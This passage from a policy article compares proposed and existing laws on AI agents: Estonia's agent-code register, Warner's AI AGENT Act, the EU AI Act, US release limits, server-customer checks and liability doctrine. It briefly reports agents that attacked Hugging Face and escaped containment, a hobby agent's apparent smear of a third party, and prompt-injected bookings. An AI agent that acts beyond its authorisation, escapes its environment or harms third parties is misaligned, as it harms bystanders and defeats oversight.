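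Estonia's data protection regulator also questioned what an entry in the register could prove, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Kratt Nation paper puts the AI agent’s leash in the receiving system*. Without a signature, a registered code may be as easy to copy as a name.

The economy minister, Liina Vahtras, replied that the codes would not give agents their own identities, but would help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name. Her reply may reassure people who worry about legal rights for software, but it doesn't address Ansper's concern, because a thief who takes over an agent does the same damage whether or not the agent has its own identity.

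Estonia's cabinet approved the bill on 12 November, but parliament has not yet passed it. Teige (2026) writes in *Estonia’s Code for AI* that the bill would amend the Public Information Act to let people register a code for an AI agent. Its purpose is to make agents' actions secure, verifiable and attributable to a specific person, according to Äripäev's *Valitsus kiitis heaks kriitikat pälvinud AI-agentide agendikoodi loomise* (2026).

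The code would belong to a person, so it wouldn't matter whether their agent used a closed or an open-weight model. But a voluntary register won't include people who want to hide, and most foreign operators aren't e-residents. The limit of one agent per person won't stop someone from running a thousand unregistered ones. The limit may also make the scheme less safe for honest users, if the same agent has to handle both their medical records and their bills. The main benefit would come later, if Estonian banks and public services refused agents without a code.

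### Warner's registry of trusted agents

US Senator Mark Warner's proposal is mainly about consumers and competition. His office presented a draft on 29 June 2026 in *Warner Unveils Discussion Draft of Legislation to Create Innovative Market*. Warner introduced the bill, S. 5051 or the AI AGENT Act, on 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The bill was before the Senate Commerce Committee later that month and has not become law. If Congress doesn't pass it by 3 January 2027, when the current session ends, someone will have to reintroduce it.

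The bill would let people appoint an agent to shop, post or manage their settings on large platforms. The platforms would have to give these agents access on fair and nondiscriminatory terms, even if the agents competed with the platform's own. According to Biometric Update, the user's authorisation would have to be documented, limited in scope and revocable.

In exchange, agents and their providers would have duties like those of a fiduciary, someone such as a trustee who must put another person's interests first. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) lists several of these duties. Agents would have to:

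- follow the user's instructions and avoid self-dealing and foreseeable harm
- protect the user's data and not use it for advertising
- keep records in real time that others can audit

Users could not waive these protections. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer law, would register providers, remove those that broke the rules and seek penalties that could grow with the number of users affected. NIST would identify or develop standards for verifying agents and their permissions. A provider with a certificate from an approved body would be presumed to comply, though others could challenge that presumption.

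CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* (2026) quotes Warner's view that agents "must be accountable to the people they serve", but the people they harm are often third parties. A duty of loyalty would help an owner whose agent wasted the owner's money, but it was not written for third parties like Shambaugh. The ban on foreseeable harm might help them if courts read it broadly.

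The registry would list companies that sell agent software, but not every agent or its owner. CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents* reported that people could use the listed software to show that a human owns an agent. A hobbyist who assembled an agent from free software might have no registered provider. The agent would then lose the guaranteed access, but it could still visit a platform through an ordinary browser, which the bill doesn't address.

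The bill also leaves open who pays when an agent makes a mistake. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive one than expected. The loss could fall on the user, the hotel, the booking platform or the agent's provider. If a malicious web page tricked the agent into making the booking, liability would be even less clear.

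### Duties on model developers

The EU AI Act requires developers to control dangers in their models but not to identify every customer. Developers of general-purpose models have had to document their models, including any acceptable use policy, since August 2025. Developers of the most capable models must also test them, reduce "systemic" risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break these rules.

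Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. The code treats large-scale hacking and loss of control as systemic risks, so it can require safeguards against some harmful customers. A single smear campaign would be far below that scale.

Releasing a model openly doesn't exempt its developer from the rules on systemic risk, but those rules largely don't cover altered copies. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally becomes its new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original, and removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that.

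The Act also requires many AI systems that deal directly with people to be designed so that those people know they are dealing with AI. It is unclear who has this duty when a hobbyist combines a free framework with a company's model. The Act's duties on users exempt people who use AI purely for personal, non-professional purposes. This exemption is reasonable for someone who wants help with email, but the operator of a hobby project like MJ Rathbun could also try to claim it.

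The updated EU Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products put on the market from 9 December 2026. A consumer could use it to claim compensation if a defective agent destroyed their personal files. It doesn't cover damage to someone's reputation, and it excludes free software supplied outside a commercial activity, which would include many hobby projects.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act focus on catastrophic risks. California requires large developers to publish how they handle these risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. New York's law is similar but allows only 72 hours for reports. Neither law requires developers to check customers' passports or ban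 customers who send spam.

### Limits on releasing a model

A US executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before their release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice.

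These limits can keep a model from everyone, including anonymous operators who would never answer a lawsuit. They also keep it from network defenders, unless the government or the developer makes exceptions. They may barely disrupt an operator whose agent already has a fallback model. The US can't use this framework to recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, and Chinese developers have little reason to take part voluntarily.

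Outsiders can't easily judge how well the system works or tell what a developer has to demonstrate before a release, because the administration was still refusing to disclose information about the framework in early November, according to The Information.

In July, Warner proposed a separate bill, the Secure AI Development Act, which would require testing before release and create a voluntary system for reporting incidents, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Such testing might have caught some failures like OpenAI's escaped agents, but only if the test environment was secure.

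### Server companies and other hosts

US efforts to make companies that rent out servers verify their customers predate today's AI agents. On 19 January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write rules requiring this verification. The concern then was that foreign hackers were renting American servers, attacking from them and disappearing before anyone could investigate.

In October 2023, President Biden added a requirement to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could be used for hacking. The Commerce Department proposed detailed rules in January 2024. Server companies and their foreign resellers would have had to collect each foreign customer's name, address, payment details and other information, and verify their identity. A company with a good programme for deterring abuse could have applied for an exemption.

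President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The 2021 order was separate, but its customer checks do not appear to have been finalized. US companies must still obey sanctions, which restrict whom they can serve, but this is much narrower than a general duty to know every customer.

The 2024 proposal would have covered an agent on a rented server, even if it used an open-weight model, but not one on a laptop at home. It targeted foreign customers, so an American hobbyist would only have had to show that they were American. An operator refused a server in the US could also have rented one from a foreign company, unless other countries had adopted similar rules.

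Other laws require hosts to respond to particular content rather than check who their customers are. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a hosting company has no general duty to monitor its customers, but it must provide a way to report illegal content and can lose its protection from liability if it ignores a valid report. In the US, by contrast, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act usually protects a host from liability for a customer's defamatory post even after the victim complains.

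At least one US law is an exception. Since May 2026, the Take It Down Act has required many platforms to remove intimate images, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request from a person who didn't consent to them. A victim can get an image removed without knowing who posted it. Extending this approach to alleged defamation would be risky, because it is harder to tell whether a damaging statement is false, and companies could use complaints to silence their critics.

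### China and Singapore

China places more responsibility on AI service providers. Under its 2023 measures on generative AI, a provider that discovers a user doing something illegal must warn, restrict or suspend the user, or take a similar step. It must also keep records and report the activity to the authorities. Separate rules on synthetic content require providers to verify users' identities, for example through a phone number or identity document.

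These rules can reach a hobbyist who hides their name from the public, because the provider should still know it. They also make it easier for the government to find people whose only offence is political speech. The 2023 measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they don't generally protect someone abroad from an agent running on a downloaded Chinese model. China's March 2026 restrictions on OpenClaw were narrower still, covering only state bodies and companies.

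Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and data, decide in advance which actions need a person's approval, test the agent before launch and monitor it afterwards. Organisations remain legally responsible for their agents. The framework is voluntary and offers little protection against operators who don't intend to be careful. It could still affect lawsuits if a court treated its advice as evidence of what a careful organisation would do.

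### Is existing law enough?

One argument against a special law for AI agents is that courts have dealt with new tools for centuries without a separate law for each. Easterbrook (1996), a judge, made this argument about the early internet in *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse*. He compared a special law of cyberspace to a law of the horse, arguing that although many cases involve horses, lawyers understand those cases better by studying general rules on contracts and injuries.

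In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal applied such a rule to a chatbot that had given a customer wrong information about a discount. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and ordered the airline to pay about C$812. Since around 2000, contract law in most US states has also allowed two "electronic agents" to form a contract without a person reviewing it.

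A second argument is that new duties would mostly burden people who already try to behave, because scammers would ignore the paperwork that might make an honest hobbyist give up an agent. Rules about today's designs could also become outdated quickly, whereas a duty to take reasonable care can change as people learn what is safe.

These arguments are persuasive when the victim knows who the operator is and the operator can pay, as Air Canada could. They are weaker for holding parties further up the chain responsible. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) argues that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for model developers. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that existing rules on unauthorised payments are only a partial analogy for an agent's mistaken purchase, since the customer may have authorised the agent but not the purchase.

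Making developers liable for more of what their customers do would give victims a defendant with money. It would also encourage developers to refuse useful work that carried any risk, and might make some stop releasing open-weight models. Even then, a victim often can't tell which model an agent used, and the original developer is harder to blame if the operator has altered the model.

A new offence would be no easier to enforce against anonymous operators than existing offences are. A narrower reform would require code hosts, server companies and payment firms to preserve an account's sign-up and payment records when they receive a credible complaint. The companies would release the records only under a court order. If the records identified the operator, a victim could sue under existing defamation or negligence law.
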